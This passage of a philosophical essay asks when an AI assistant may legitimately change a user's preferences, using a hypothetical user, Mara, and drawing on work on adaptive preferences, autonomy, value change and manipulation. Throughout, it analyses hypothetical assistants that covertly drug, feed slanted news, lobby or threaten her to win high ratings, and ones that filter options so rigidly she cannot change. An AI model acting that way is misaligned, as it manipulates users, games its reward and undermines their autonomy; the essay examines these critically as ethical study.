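This test would be convenient for AI developers because it needs only a person's rankings at two times. But every version of Plan B would fail it, including the one in which Mara asked for help, because they all end with her preferring the inland town to the coast. An assistant could also easily pass the test by stopping once she no longer cared either way.

### Covert influence

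Colburn's own proposal is that an influence on someone is covert if the explanation for her preference is necessarily hidden from her, meaning that it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. It isn't enough that she happens not to know.

Colburn borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A cinema flashes single frames of ice cream on the screen during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice, and in the interval people want ice cream. They think they want it because ice cream is nice. Some may still want it after learning about the frames, but Colburn argues that the explanation for their desire then changes. Either they find their own reasons for having an ice cream, or they start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving.

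The fox is in a similar position. He couldn't go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. But Mara can know exactly why she joined the choir, and the choir may still help her to settle.

Colburn bases the test on a view of autonomy as deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. If someone joins a choir because she thinks singing is worthwhile, any good explanation of why she joined will include that reason. But the reasons a brainwashed cult member gives don't explain her commitment at all, so she hasn't decided on it for herself. Colburn concedes that this argument will not persuade people who understand autonomy differently or think it unimportant.

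Colburn also says that adaptive preference formation is always covert, which seems too strong if the term covers everything people usually mean by it. Breakey counts someone as having adapted even if she didn't notice why a hopeless desire was fading. Suppose Mara gradually stops thinking about the sea, and a friend remarks that she has probably given up because the rents are so high. She might well agree and be glad of it. The explanation was hidden from her, but it remains true once she hears it. Colburn's test therefore treats Mara differently from the fox, although both have stopped wanting something they couldn't get.

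### Reasons that change with the options

Other philosophers think the problem lies in the person's reasons. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, argues that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences, while sour grapes doesn't. As Colburn summarizes the view, the fox changes how he ranks particular things without reconsidering what makes things of that kind desirable, whereas someone who plans her character can also adjust her reasons. If Mara now ranks the inland town first but still believes that beaches and sea air matter most in a place to live, her ranking doesn't follow from her reasons. It would follow if woods and hills had come to matter more to her.

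*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2020) also treats sour grapes as an error of reasoning, but locates the error elsewhere, in letting the fact that something is unavailable change one's view of what is good about it, or of how much that good matters. For example, someone with a long commute wants a car that uses little fuel and cares less about an elegant interior. She then learns that she can't buy the economical car. She now has a good reason to buy another one, but no reason to decide that fuel economy matters less than she thought, since her commute is as long as ever.

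The two accounts seem to conflict. Bovens thinks better of people whose reasons change along with their ranking than of people whose ranking changes alone. On the 2020 account, the change of reasons may itself be the problem if it happened only because an option became unavailable. The 2020 account is more useful against a patient assistant, which could work on Mara's reasons as well as her ranking until her views about the inland town were fully coherent.

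It doesn't settle the matter, though, because Plan B needn't lead Mara to reason from "I can't live there" to "it isn't nice there". The slanted feed gives her what looks like good evidence that the coast is unpleasant. She draws a sensible conclusion from it, so in that version the fault lies with whoever chose the stories.

### Judging an adapted preference afterwards

Perhaps it doesn't matter how a preference began if the person is content to keep it. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many of the adaptive preferences other philosophers have dismissed are fully rational, and that the person's own appraisal separates these from the irrational ones. According to Breakey, Bruckner considers a preference rational if the person would endorse it after examining it, even if she didn't acquire it autonomously.

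Breakey supports this with the case of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, whatever her parents did. The same seems true of Mara once Plan B has worked. If somebody then discovered what the assistant had done, taking her to the coast against her will would not remedy it.

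But we can respect Amy's love of tennis without approving of her parents, and Bruckner's test evaluates only the preference, not how it was formed. A preference instilled by a skilled assistant would also pass. If Plan B works well enough, Mara will examine her liking for the hills and endorse it.

Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that on all the most widely defended theories of well-being, the same adaptive preference can be good for a person judged from one point in time and bad for her judged from another. Some experiences transform people so thoroughly that what they have adapted to becomes better for them, as they now are, than the alternative would be. Judged from before the change, however, a different transformative experience might have been better for them.

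In Mara's case, this would mean the inland town may be best for her after Plan B, even if Plan B was a bad choice to make for her. It explains why a later rating of 10 can be accurate but weak evidence of whether the assistant chose well. It does not show that Plan B was the worse choice beforehand, since Plan A had a 60% chance of leaving her inland and unhappy.

Breakey adds that an adapted preference can give someone a genuine reason to consent to something or refuse it, but is a poor reason for deciding what opportunities other people should have, because they may not face the limits that made it sensible. If Mara has come to terms with the hills, her rating gives her assistant's developers no reason to show fewer coastal flats to everybody else.

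### Whether adaptation itself is the problem

In *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, the philosopher Dale Dorsey (2017) argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. He doesn't say whether the examples are problematic.

Two imaginary widows illustrate the claim. One has stopped wanting medical care because she knows she won't get any. The other doesn't want it because a healer has convinced her that doctors make people ill. Only the first has adapted to her situation, but both need a doctor. Both cases seem to trouble us because the women are going without care. Adults who have given up wanting to fly like birds have also adapted, but nobody worries about them.

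*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, as in the example of the economical car. Dorsey could agree that this is a mistake but deny that adaptation explains it. A buyer might also decide that fuel economy doesn't matter because she likes the man selling the other car. Something irrelevant has then altered her view of what is good, just as in the original example, even though she hasn't lost an option.

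If Dorsey is right, we can't condemn Mara's new preference simply because it fits what she can have. The defender of Plan B also can't excuse the change simply by pointing out that people adapt all the time and are often better off for it. We still need to know what was good or bad about this particular change.

### When an assistant does the adapting

The fox differs from Mara in that nobody did anything to it. Elster distinguishes adaptation, which is endogenous because it arises from a person's own pain at wanting what she can't have, from manipulation, which is exogenous because someone else shapes her wants on purpose. He says we can condemn manipulation "out of hand" for its effect on autonomy, and possibly on welfare too.

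The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can do this very well. On one reading, rulers deliberately make their subjects content. He thinks this is implausible, because such states of mind tend to come about only as by-products of what rulers do for other reasons. On another reading, contentment arises because it is useful to the rulers. Elster replies that subjects adapt because constant frustration is unbearable for them, and that the usefulness of their contentment to rulers doesn't explain how it came about.

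This reply is less convincing for an AI system trained on ratings. Training favours whatever messages earn high ratings, so the benefit gained from users' contentment would partly explain that contentment. Elster's picture includes no such link between the rulers' benefit and the way their subjects' wants form.

Elster's distinction is also hard to apply when an assistant leads someone to adapt on her own. Suppose Mara's assistant never mentions the hills or the sea, but leaves out the affordable coastal listings, so that she sees only flats she can't afford. She concludes that the coast is out of reach, and over the next year she talks herself out of wanting it. The change in her wants comes from within, as the fox's did, but the assistant made the coast seem out of reach.

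Elster argues that if a person wants to do something, is free to do it and is free not to do it, then a lack of alternatives cannot have shaped the want. He adds that the person must know that she is free. Mara could have had a flat by the sea but didn't know it, so her contentment with the inland town fails this condition. An assistant that showed her the listings and let her turn them down would give her much better reason to trust her contentment.

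### Colburn's test and the five versions of Plan B

Colburn wasn't writing about AI, but we can apply his test to each of the assistant's five methods by asking whether the true explanation of Mara's new preference could still hold if she knew it.

| Version | What explains her new preference | Could it still do so if she knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret drug | A chemical in her tea | Colburn's reasoning suggests not, but this is doubtful |
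| Slanted feed | A selection of stories that she takes to be fair | No |
| Chosen facts | True drawbacks of the coast | Only if the drawbacks still persuade her |
| Requested help | The choir, the walks and her own decision | Yes |
| Bathing lake | She enjoys swimming there | Yes |

The slanted feed is the clearest case of covert influence. It works because Mara takes the stories for ordinary news, and she would discount them if she knew why she was getting them. The requested help is just as clearly open. Colburn even allows for someone who has failed to change her own wants and so asks an expert to change them using methods hidden from her. She still knows about the decision to use those methods. On that view, Mara could ask her assistant for a slanted feed.

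The version in which the assistant chooses the facts may pass or fail the test, depending on what Mara believes about the assistant, even though the facts it gives her are the same. If she thinks she is getting a balanced account, the assistant's selection partly explains her preference, and it would influence her less if she knew about it. But if she understands that the assistant is making a case for staying, as a lawyer does for a client, and is still persuaded, nothing covert explains her preference.

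The drug is a difficult case for Colburn, even though most people would condemn it before the other versions. The cinema's trick arguably stops explaining anyone's desire once they know about it, but a strong enough drug might keep working. Mara could understand exactly what it had done and still prefer the hills because of it. Colburn would probably say that she must then either have found reasons of her own or feel the preference as an alien craving. But an effective drug might do neither, and leave her with a warm liking for the hills that she can't justify and doesn't mind. The drug was secret, but its effect didn't depend on the secrecy, so Colburn's test as he states it may not rule it out.

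The bathing lake case easily passes this test. Mara knows that she likes swimming in the lake and that she misses the sea less than she used to. She doesn't know that her assistant lobbied the council to build it so that she would stop wanting to move. If she found out, she might be furious with the assistant and still go swimming that afternoon.

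## Whose endorsement makes a change of values legitimate

If Mara could be furious about the lobbying and still enjoy the lake, she would approve of her new taste but not of how she came by it. Perhaps the change is legitimate only if she approves. In the simplest version of this idea, an assistant may change what someone wants if and only if that person endorses the change. This leaves open whether she must endorse the new preference, the process that led to it, or both, and whether she must do so beforehand or afterwards. Her answers before and after can differ because Plan B changes her.

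### Desires that a person stands behind

Philosophers developed this idea in the 1970s as part of a theory of autonomy, or self-government. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin wanted to explain which decisions deserve protection from paternalistic interference. They thought a decision deserves protection if it comes from the person's own values and commitments, and they described this in terms of a hierarchy of desires.

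Frankfurt concentrated on second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. A Pomona College summary of his 1971 essay describes two drug addicts. The unwilling addict takes the drug but wants not to want it, so he acts on a desire he has rejected. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has the same craving but no view about whether it should move him to act.

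In *The Concept of Autonomy*, Dworkin (1981) wrote that people are autonomous if they identify with their desires, goals and values, but he added the condition that nothing has influenced this identification in a way that makes it alien to them. He called this condition procedural independence.

These theories give sensible verdicts on Mara's case before the assistant acts. If she is sick of longing for the sea, the longing resembles the unwilling addict's craving, and helping her lose it serves her will. If she treasures the longing, the secret drug takes away a desire she identifies with. But once the drug has worked, she may identify just as fully with her liking for the hills. The verdict then depends entirely on procedural independence, which Dworkin's formula does not spell out.

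"Identify" is also hard to define. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel* (1988), points out that if it only means acknowledging a desire as one's own, people can identify with desires they are stuck with. If it means approving of the desire, nobody can autonomously have a desire they disapprove of, and autonomous people would have to be perfect in their own eyes.

### The wife who wants to obey

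Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who reluctantly washes the dishes is a problem for this hierarchy as well as for Elster. Friedman used the example to attack the assumption that higher-order desires make up a person's "true self". The wife was brought up to obey her husband, and her upbringing shaped her principles more than any other part of her. If we ask which desire she endorses, she will name the one her upbringing gave her, even though her dislike of the dishes seems to reveal more about what she wants.

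Some people in her position feel no reluctance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers and moves to a new city for his job. She tends not to form interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. Her desires agree at every level, so on Frankfurt's account she seems autonomous.

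Philosophers disagree about whether to accept this. Friedman later argued that even a preference to stay with an abusive husband can be autonomous if it reflects what the woman cares about most. She added that such a woman is less autonomous than one who rejects norms that devalue autonomy. Others reply that the Deferential Wife's approval shouldn't count if her upbringing never let her reflect on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* says that theories based on reflection set fairly strict conditions of this sort, and that it is unclear whether victims of oppression meet them.

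Once some approvals don't count, we need a way to tell which ones do. Irving Thalberg objected that if an approval has to be autonomous, it seems to need approval from a higher level, which needs approval in turn, and so on. If the series stops somewhere, a person's autonomy depends on a desire that she does not hold autonomously. Christman calls this the ab initio problem (Latin for "from the beginning").

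Frankfurt answered in 1987 that the series can stop when someone commits to a desire decisively, which means believing that no further accurate inquiry would change her mind. Christman replies that a hypnotist could produce this state. The hypnotist might even instruct her to go on identifying with the desire after learning about the hypnosis.

Friedman instead gives no level special authority and asks whether a person's desires, values and principles fit together. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), Christman objects that brainwashers could produce coherent desires too, by conditioning someone so severely that she builds a coherent life around their directives.

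### How the desire came about

Many philosophers have concluded that we have to look at how a desire arose. Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, explains the argument with "psychological twins", two people with the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while the other had them implanted by brainwashers against her will. Most people want to say that only the first is autonomous, but no test of their present minds alone can distinguish them. According to Weimer, Frankfurt appears willing to deny that they differ in autonomy.

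Christman's 1991 theory was historical in this sense. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions, which come to this:

- The person did not resist the development of the desire while paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
- Factors that inhibit self-reflection do not explain her lack of resistance.
- Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

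Mara would have poured her tea away if she had seen the drug going into it, and she would have found another news source if she had known how the assistant chose her news, so both changes fail. The choir case passes easily. The bathing lake case is less clear because the theory doesn't specify where a process begins. Mara would not have resisted a growing taste for lake swimming, but she might well have resisted if she had traced it back to the assistant's lobbying.

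The theory also has trouble with very deep desires. Paul Benson describes a successful 18-year-old student who spends a lot of time and money on her appearance and feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look". He argues that she absorbed the fashion industry's norms so thoroughly that she would not have resisted them even if she had noticed it happening.

Christman later proposed a different test, asking whether a person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on its history. But Weimer points out that her reaction would depend on the mind she has now. The brainwashed twin might learn everything about her past and still not feel alienated, because the brainwashers gave her the values she would use to judge it.

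Alfred Mele's theory puts more weight on control. As Weimer reports, Mele holds that a person is compelled to have a value if, among other things, she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as assessing and revising her values, and the bypassing left her practically unable to shed it. The drug bypasses those capacities, so it is a case of compulsion if Mara can't shed its effect. The slanted feed is harder to classify because it works through her judgement by giving her slanted stories, and she might drop her new preference if someone corrected them. Mele's condition is sufficient for compulsion, but a method that doesn't meet it could still be wrong.

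Mele also shows that approving of a desire when it begins isn't enough. Alice, an addiction specialist, carefully decides to become addicted to heroin so that she can study the experience first-hand. Later she learns that the experiment is more dangerous than she realised, judges it best to get rid of the desire, and finds that she can't. Although she fully approved of acquiring the desire, she no longer governs herself in having it. Similarly, even if Mara asks for help to stop pining for the sea, she may want to change her mind in the spring, and the assistant should leave her able to do so.

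### Approval in advance

Suppose an assistant may change Mara's values only if she approves beforehand. This rule forbids the drug, assuming she wants to keep her love of the sea. Applied generally, it would also forbid much of what parents and teachers do. Children who learn to read come to want things they could not have asked for, and many teenagers discover that they like a novel only after someone makes them finish it.

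The rule also disadvantages people who formed their wants in deprivation. The Deferential Wife would probably turn down a course designed to help her take her own interests seriously. In her work on female genital cutting, Diana Meyers supports education programmes that encourage women to explore their feelings about sexuality and to imagine the lives of women elsewhere who share their religion. A programme that accepted only people who already wanted to change their values would exclude most of those it could help.

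In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul describes experiences that teach people things they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Before having a child, for example, a woman can't know what being a parent will be like for her, and parenthood may alter the values by which she would judge it. The choice to have a child can look irrational by her present values but rational by her later ones. Paul suggests that she might instead choose by asking whether she wants to discover what that life would be like and who she would become.

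An uninformed refusal isn't consent. A defender of Plan B could argue from Paul's account that Mara's refusal to become someone who loves the hills may be uninformed, since she has never been happy inland, but she would still not have agreed to the change. People also choose for themselves to make the kind of discovery Paul describes, and someone's not knowing what parenthood is like doesn't give others permission to make them a parent.

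Agnes Callard argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that people can rationally acquire new values. Someone may suspect that classical music has a value she can't yet hear, and take a class to find out. She acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, which rests on a partial grasp of a value she hopes to understand better. She couldn't fully endorse the result in advance, but her own effort connects her old values to her new ones.

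Mara might aspire in this way by noticing that her neighbours love the hills, wondering what she is missing and going on some evening walks to find out. An assistant could help by suggesting paths. In Plan B, she isn't trying to learn to value anything new, and the assistant does what an aspiring person would do for herself. Still, we can't require aspiration for every acceptable change, because good teaching often begins before the pupil has any idea of what there is to value.

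Richard Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) treats the problem as one of combining several points of view. A person deciding whether to have a child would give some weight to the values of her past, present and future selves and choose the option that does best overall, so neither her earlier nor her later values alone can rule out an option.

This is attractive when people choose for themselves. For Mara's assistant, it leads back to the weighted scores for her two desires, where equal weights slightly favoured Plan B. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that combining a person's preferences over time raises difficult questions about the weights. It also objects that combining them ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person rather than a series of moments. An assistant adds a further difficulty, because its own plan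 determines which future self's preferences are counted, and so it can influence the result.

### Approval afterwards

If later approval is enough, education counts as legitimate. Most adults are glad that somebody taught them to read, and the Deferential Wife might be grateful for the course. But Plan B also passes if it works thoroughly enough, as it did on Bruckner's test. Telling Mara the whole story wouldn't necessarily change this, because the assistant, like Christman's hypnotist, could first persuade her that methods don't matter when the result is good.

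An obvious repair is to consult Mara's meta-preferences, since these might have stayed the same. Suppose she can want the sea or the hills, and can also wish to be a person who wants the sea or the hills. Her want matches her wish in two of the four combinations and conflicts with it in the other two. When she asks for help, she wants the sea but wishes she wanted the hills, and the choir and the walks resolve the conflict. The secret drug moves her from one combination without conflict to the other. We could therefore allow an assistant to change her wants only in the direction her meta-preferences already favour.

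The assistant can get round this rule by working in stages. Over the winter it makes her tired of longing for the sea, perhaps by remarking on how much time she spends looking at flats. In the spring she sincerely asks for help to get over it, and the assistant suggests a choir. The assistant does nothing wrong in the spring. To object to what it did in the winter, we would have to appeal to her preferences about her meta-preferences, but the assistant could have influenced those even earlier.

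*The self-unalignment problem*, a post about how AI should serve people whose own desires conflict, argues that considering meta-preferences moves the conflict up a level, where there are probably many stable combinations of preferences and meta-preferences, and possibly infinitely many. One commenter accepted this, arguing that many of these combinations are good and that we only need a way of reasoning that is trustworthy by our own standards. The post's author replied that the worry was less about the number of stable combinations than about ending up in a bad one through a process nobody understood.

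Mara could flourish by the sea or in the hills, so it isn't a problem that both outcomes are stable. But the assistant can choose where she ends up, and she will approve of either place once she is there.

### Before and after in the coast case

Suppose that Mara treasures her love of the sea in every version except the one where she asks for help. Her answers would probably look like this:

| Version | Does she approve in advance? | Does she approve of her new preference? | Does she approve of the method once she knows it? |
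|---|---|---|---|
| Secret drug | No | Yes | Probably not, unless the drug changes that too |
| Slanted feed | No | Yes, while she believes the stories | Probably not |
| Chosen facts | She may agree to hear the case for staying | Yes | Yes, if she knew it was one-sided |
| Requested help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bathing lake | Yes to a lake, no to losing the sea | Yes | Yes to the lake, probably not to its purpose |

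Her approval of the new preference can't show whether the change was legitimate, because she ends up approving in every version of the case. What she later thinks of the method is better evidence, but only if the assistant hasn't changed the values she uses to judge methods.

Whether Mara would approve in advance depends on what she is asked. She would say no to losing her love of the sea, but she might agree to hear the arguments for staying, knowing that they could change her mind. Similarly, in the flood warning case, she never wanted to stop liking the coast, but she would surely have agreed to hear the truth about the streets she liked. Asking in advance about methods is therefore more promising than asking about outcomes. It also allows much adult education, since students can agree to a course without knowing what they will value at the end.

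### Preferences about how preferences change

Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, separate these two questions. They use the term "preference-change preference" for a preference about how preferences form. Mara might be happy to end up loving the hills but object to a drug causing the change. Franklin and colleagues propose a new field, preference science, to study how AI systems change what people want. They also distinguish preference change in general from permissible change and from manipulation.

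Franklin and colleagues also criticise a common way of avoiding the problem, which is to serve the preferences people would have with full information, no pressure and time to reflect. That choice of conditions is itself a meta-preference. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional parts of their lives, and they would not accept what they might choose when calm and fully informed. They add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

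Franklin and colleagues draw on other people's standards to say which changes are permissible. They cite Colburn's objection to influences that people can't understand, a draft European rule against harmful subliminal techniques, and guidance for designers on how to influence behaviour fairly. They conclude that people have strong reason to prefer methods that are not manipulative, are designed with their best interests in mind and help them towards their goals. They don't tell designers which methods are manipulative, but they call on society to develop legal and ethical frameworks that would.

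We could instead let each person's preferences about how her preferences change decide. Christman accepts something close to this. He says that for any process someone names as destroying autonomy, he can imagine a person who autonomously wants to form her choices that way, and for her the process would express self-government. So if Mara freely and knowingly asked for the drug, it would be no more objectionable than the choir. This is plausible for a single informed request, but less so when an assistant has spent the winter making her more open to drugs.

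### Changes a person can steer

Ammann's *The Value Change Problem* (2023), a sequence of posts on AI ethics, argues that AI systems must not cause illegitimate value change or prevent legitimate value change. "Legitimate" describes how a change comes about, much as it describes how a government comes to power. Ammann avoids judging changes by whether the new values are good, because a change in a person's values also changes the standard by which that person would judge those values.

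Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel is bored by it but suspects that he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he appreciates it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz but becomes obsessed within weeks when a recommendation system supplies a stream of videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change largely legitimate, Elsa's largely illegitimate and Finley's a mixture of the two.

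All three end up with the same taste. According to Ammann, they differ in how far they determined the process themselves and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Even if Elsa joined the cult freely, it exploited her psychology in ways that undermined her ability to do so. The videos may have weakened Finley's control, but much less than the cult weakened Elsa's.

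The ability to steer gives at least part of a line between legitimate and illegitimate changes, and it handles the extremes of the coast case well. Mara can leave the choir whenever she likes, but she can't do anything about a drug she doesn't know she has taken. Plan B is harder to classify when it is a slow campaign. She could mute the assistant on any day of the year, so in one sense she can always stop it, but at first she sees nothing to stop and by the end she doesn't want to. The ability to steer protects her only if she knows what is happening and still has the values that would lead her to object.

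One commenter argued that a change can be acceptable even if the person can't stop it halfway, just as crossing a hanging bridge can be sensible even if stopping in the middle is dangerous. The commenter thought a change with no way to turn back could be acceptable if both the present person and a wiser, better-informed version of that person would endorse it. Ammann found the example somewhat persuasive but doubted that there is a single wiser version of each person, or that we could know what it would accept. Ammann also admitted that insisting on legitimacy would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful, unless people could somehow opt out, but thinks that giving up on legitimacy risks much worse outcomes.

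Another comment shows how precommitment can go wrong in the other direction. Suppose Gandhi is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. Each pill makes him more willing to take the next, so he signs a legal agreement limiting what his future self may do. His later self may resent the agreement. Gandhi has knowingly and freely set one version of himself against another, and the commenter couldn't say whether that was legitimate. Appealing to self-determination doesn't tell us which Gandhi should decide.

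Ammann's claim also covers changes that an AI prevents. A society that stopped people from taking up pursuits that might change their values would be authoritarian, even if it never altered anyone's mind. Ammann worries that AI could do something similar by serving people's stated values too rigidly. If an assistant recommends hobbies that fit George's existing values, he may never come across the hobby that would have given him a new value.

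Mara's assistant could make this mistake while trying hard to avoid Plan B. After recording that she wants the sea, it might filter out every inland choir, footpath and festival. Her original preference would survive mainly because she never met anything that could change it. If Ammann is right, this lock-in would wrong her too, so an assistant can't avoid wronging her merely by keeping her as she was.

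### Standards for a good assistant

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They accept that an assistant can often serve the preferences a person would have with better information, but think this works only when people's preferences change because they learn something. If Mara's values drift, or she deliberately takes up a new way of life, her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones, and more information would not settle which the assistant should follow.

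Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should meet standards suited to their roles. A tutoring system would answer to the standards of good tutoring, and a general assistant to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would help Mara make an informed decision and leave the decision to her. It would not claim to be certain about what she values, or pretend to know which option is better when a choice is truly hard. They say it would also let her values grow and change through "normatively acceptable" forms of exploration, reflection, volition and even drift, without manipulating or restricting them.

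That phrase presupposes a line between legitimate and illegitimate change, for which the paper refers to Ammann. But its proposal changes who gives the endorsement. Everyone with a stake in these systems would negotiate the standards, and developers would train systems on people's judgements of what good assistance looks like. Mara's assistant could not then loosen the rules by influencing Mara. Similarly, a doctor who talks a patient into waiving confidentiality for the doctor's own benefit still answers to the profession.

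A public standard is harder to reshape than one person's meta-preferences, but assistants that talk to millions of people could gradually change what the public regards as good assistance. People may also have learned their standards in unjust conditions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many social norms are oppressive. A community that raises women to defer to their husbands might well approve of an assistant that encourages them to do so.

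Even a fair and well-informed group would have to decide which methods of changing values to allow. It could quickly agree to forbid the secret drug and permit the choir. It would probably take much longer to decide about the assistant that makes a true but one-sided case for staying inland, because friends, campaigners and salespeople all do the same.

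## Persuasion, manipulation and how a change is brought about

A friend who argues that Mara should stay inland and a stranger who drugs her tea may want the same thing for her but use different methods. A rule based on method would allow an assistant to change what she wants by some means and forbid others, however well the change turned out. If someone defended Plan B by pointing to Mara's later contentment, she could reply that nobody should have worked on her in that way, even to give her a life she likes. But we would still need to explain which methods are wrong and why, without just listing the ones that seem bad.

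### Argument, force and what lies between

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind with facts, reasons and evidence that she can weigh for herself. According to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), it succeeds only if the evidence withstands her scrutiny. The flood warning is an example, because Mara could look up the records, decide that the view is worth a few wet weeks, and keep looking for a flat.

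Coercion means leaving someone only one acceptable choice. For example, the assistant could threaten to send Mara's private messages to her employer if she took a job on the coast. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out that coercion leaves a person's ability to make decisions intact and relies on it. Mara would stay because she understood the threat, but she would still want the sea, so she would give a rating of 2. An assistant trained on her ratings therefore gains little from coercion, whereas it would get a 10 if it could change what she wants.

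Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives reasons to doubt that everything in between counts as manipulation. For example, people who dress up for an interview give the employer little evidence of what they are like on an ordinary day, but it would be odd to call this manipulation.

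We also can't define manipulation as wrongful influence. The philosopher Allen Wood argues that a word like "manipulation" is more useful in moral argument if it refers to facts that give us reason to condemn something. If "manipulative" meant "wrong", we would have to know that Plan B was wrong before we could call it manipulative.

### Four accounts of manipulation

The common idea that manipulation bypasses reason fits only some cases. Subliminal advertising, like the cinema's hidden frames of ice cream, would be one if it worked as well as people imagine, and the secret drug works on Mara in much the same way. But most of what we call manipulation gives people something to think about. A guilt trip, for example, works only if the victim dwells on what she has supposedly done. Widening the account to cover every non-rational influence makes it too broad, because it then counts graphic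 pictures of what smoking does to people as manipulation.

Massimo Renzo argues that manipulators exploit a person's reasoning instead of bypassing it. They count on her to respond to reasons, and they arrange things so that she does the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. The slanted feed fits this account because it relies on Mara being sensible enough to be put off by storms. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that accounts of this kind have to specify which reasons they mean, since the reasons a person thinks she has can differ from the reasons she actually has.

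Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum think the problem is secrecy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't conscious of it and couldn't easily become so. This explains why misdirection and gaslighting (making people doubt their own judgement) are manipulative. The definition also applies more clearly to the secret drug than Colburn's test did, because Mara didn't know about the drug when it changed her, even if it would have worked without the secrecy.

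Nagging is a problem for this account, because a teenager who nags for a phone hides neither the method nor the aim. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest defending the account by classing an influence that people know about as persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't. But a tired parent who buys the phone to get some peace seems to be neither persuaded nor coerced, since the parent hasn't heard a good argument and could have refused.

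*Autonomy and online manipulation* criticises Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum on another point. It argues that people can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so we need experiments to find out whether manipulative technology reduces their autonomy.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have ideals, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short. A false belief falls short, as does an emotion that doesn't suit the situation. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The slanted feed similarly gives Mara a false picture of the coast. Emotional blackmail is harder to explain this way, since the victim may be right to believe that a friend will sulk.

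The secret drug also poses a problem for the trickery account. It makes Mara like the hills, which are likeable, and it needn't give her any false beliefs. If a desire is faulty only when its object isn't worth wanting, the drug hasn't produced a faulty state.

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe manipulation by pressure. In their example, a doctor makes clear that refusing a medicine will upset him, and the intimidated patient takes it without being convinced. This account covers nagging and emotional blackmail, but not pure misdirection. Mara's assistant could apply pressure by sounding hurt whenever she opened a coastal listing. That would change what she does more easily than what she wants, though a year of it might wear down her wish.

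If manipulation can be either trickery or pressure, we would want to know what the two have in common. Noggle's more recent answer is that both lead people into mistakes. Trickery gives them a faulty mental state, while pressure makes them act against their better judgement.

Shlomo Cohen doubts that any definition of manipulation will work. He thinks influences are more or less manipulative depending on how closely they resemble operating a person like a machine, with no sharp boundary. If he is right, a line based on method will be blurred. It may then be more useful to follow Anne Barnhill's advice, which is to identify the feature that makes people complain of manipulation and ask whether that feature is a problem. We can object to the drug because it leaves no role for Mara's judgement, and to the feed because it misleads her judgement, without settling what "manipulation" means.

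Even clear manipulation may sometimes be justified. The encyclopedia gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping her resolution. The friend may well be doing the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. Similarly, if Mara had decided to stay inland, an assistant that used guilt to hold her to it would be supporting her own decision, but the choir would still be a better method.

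### Nudges and the chooser's own judgement

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term "nudge" for a way of presenting choices that predictably changes what people do without removing options or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, a cafeteria might put fruit at eye level. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear that 90% of patients survive than when they hear that 10% die. It isn't obvious whether a surgeon who uses this effect to steer a patient is manipulating them.

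Defenders of nudges point out that the surgeon has to put the figures in some order. Critics reply with the case of a man on a crowded underground train who can't avoid bumping into people. He deliberately bumps a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes, so that the rival misses an interview. The crowding doesn't excuse him. Similarly, Mara's assistant has to list flats in some order, but this doesn't entitle it to put the dampest coastal ones first.

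Thaler and Sunstein's standard is that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This works well when people already know what they want, as when a driver follows a satnav. Sunstein acknowledges that it gives no unique answer when people would be content with the result of either nudge, or when the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. Both are true of Mara, who would approve of either place once she was settled there. The standard therefore doesn't settle which way the assistant should nudge her, so we have to look at the methods themselves.

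### True facts, careless arguments and good company

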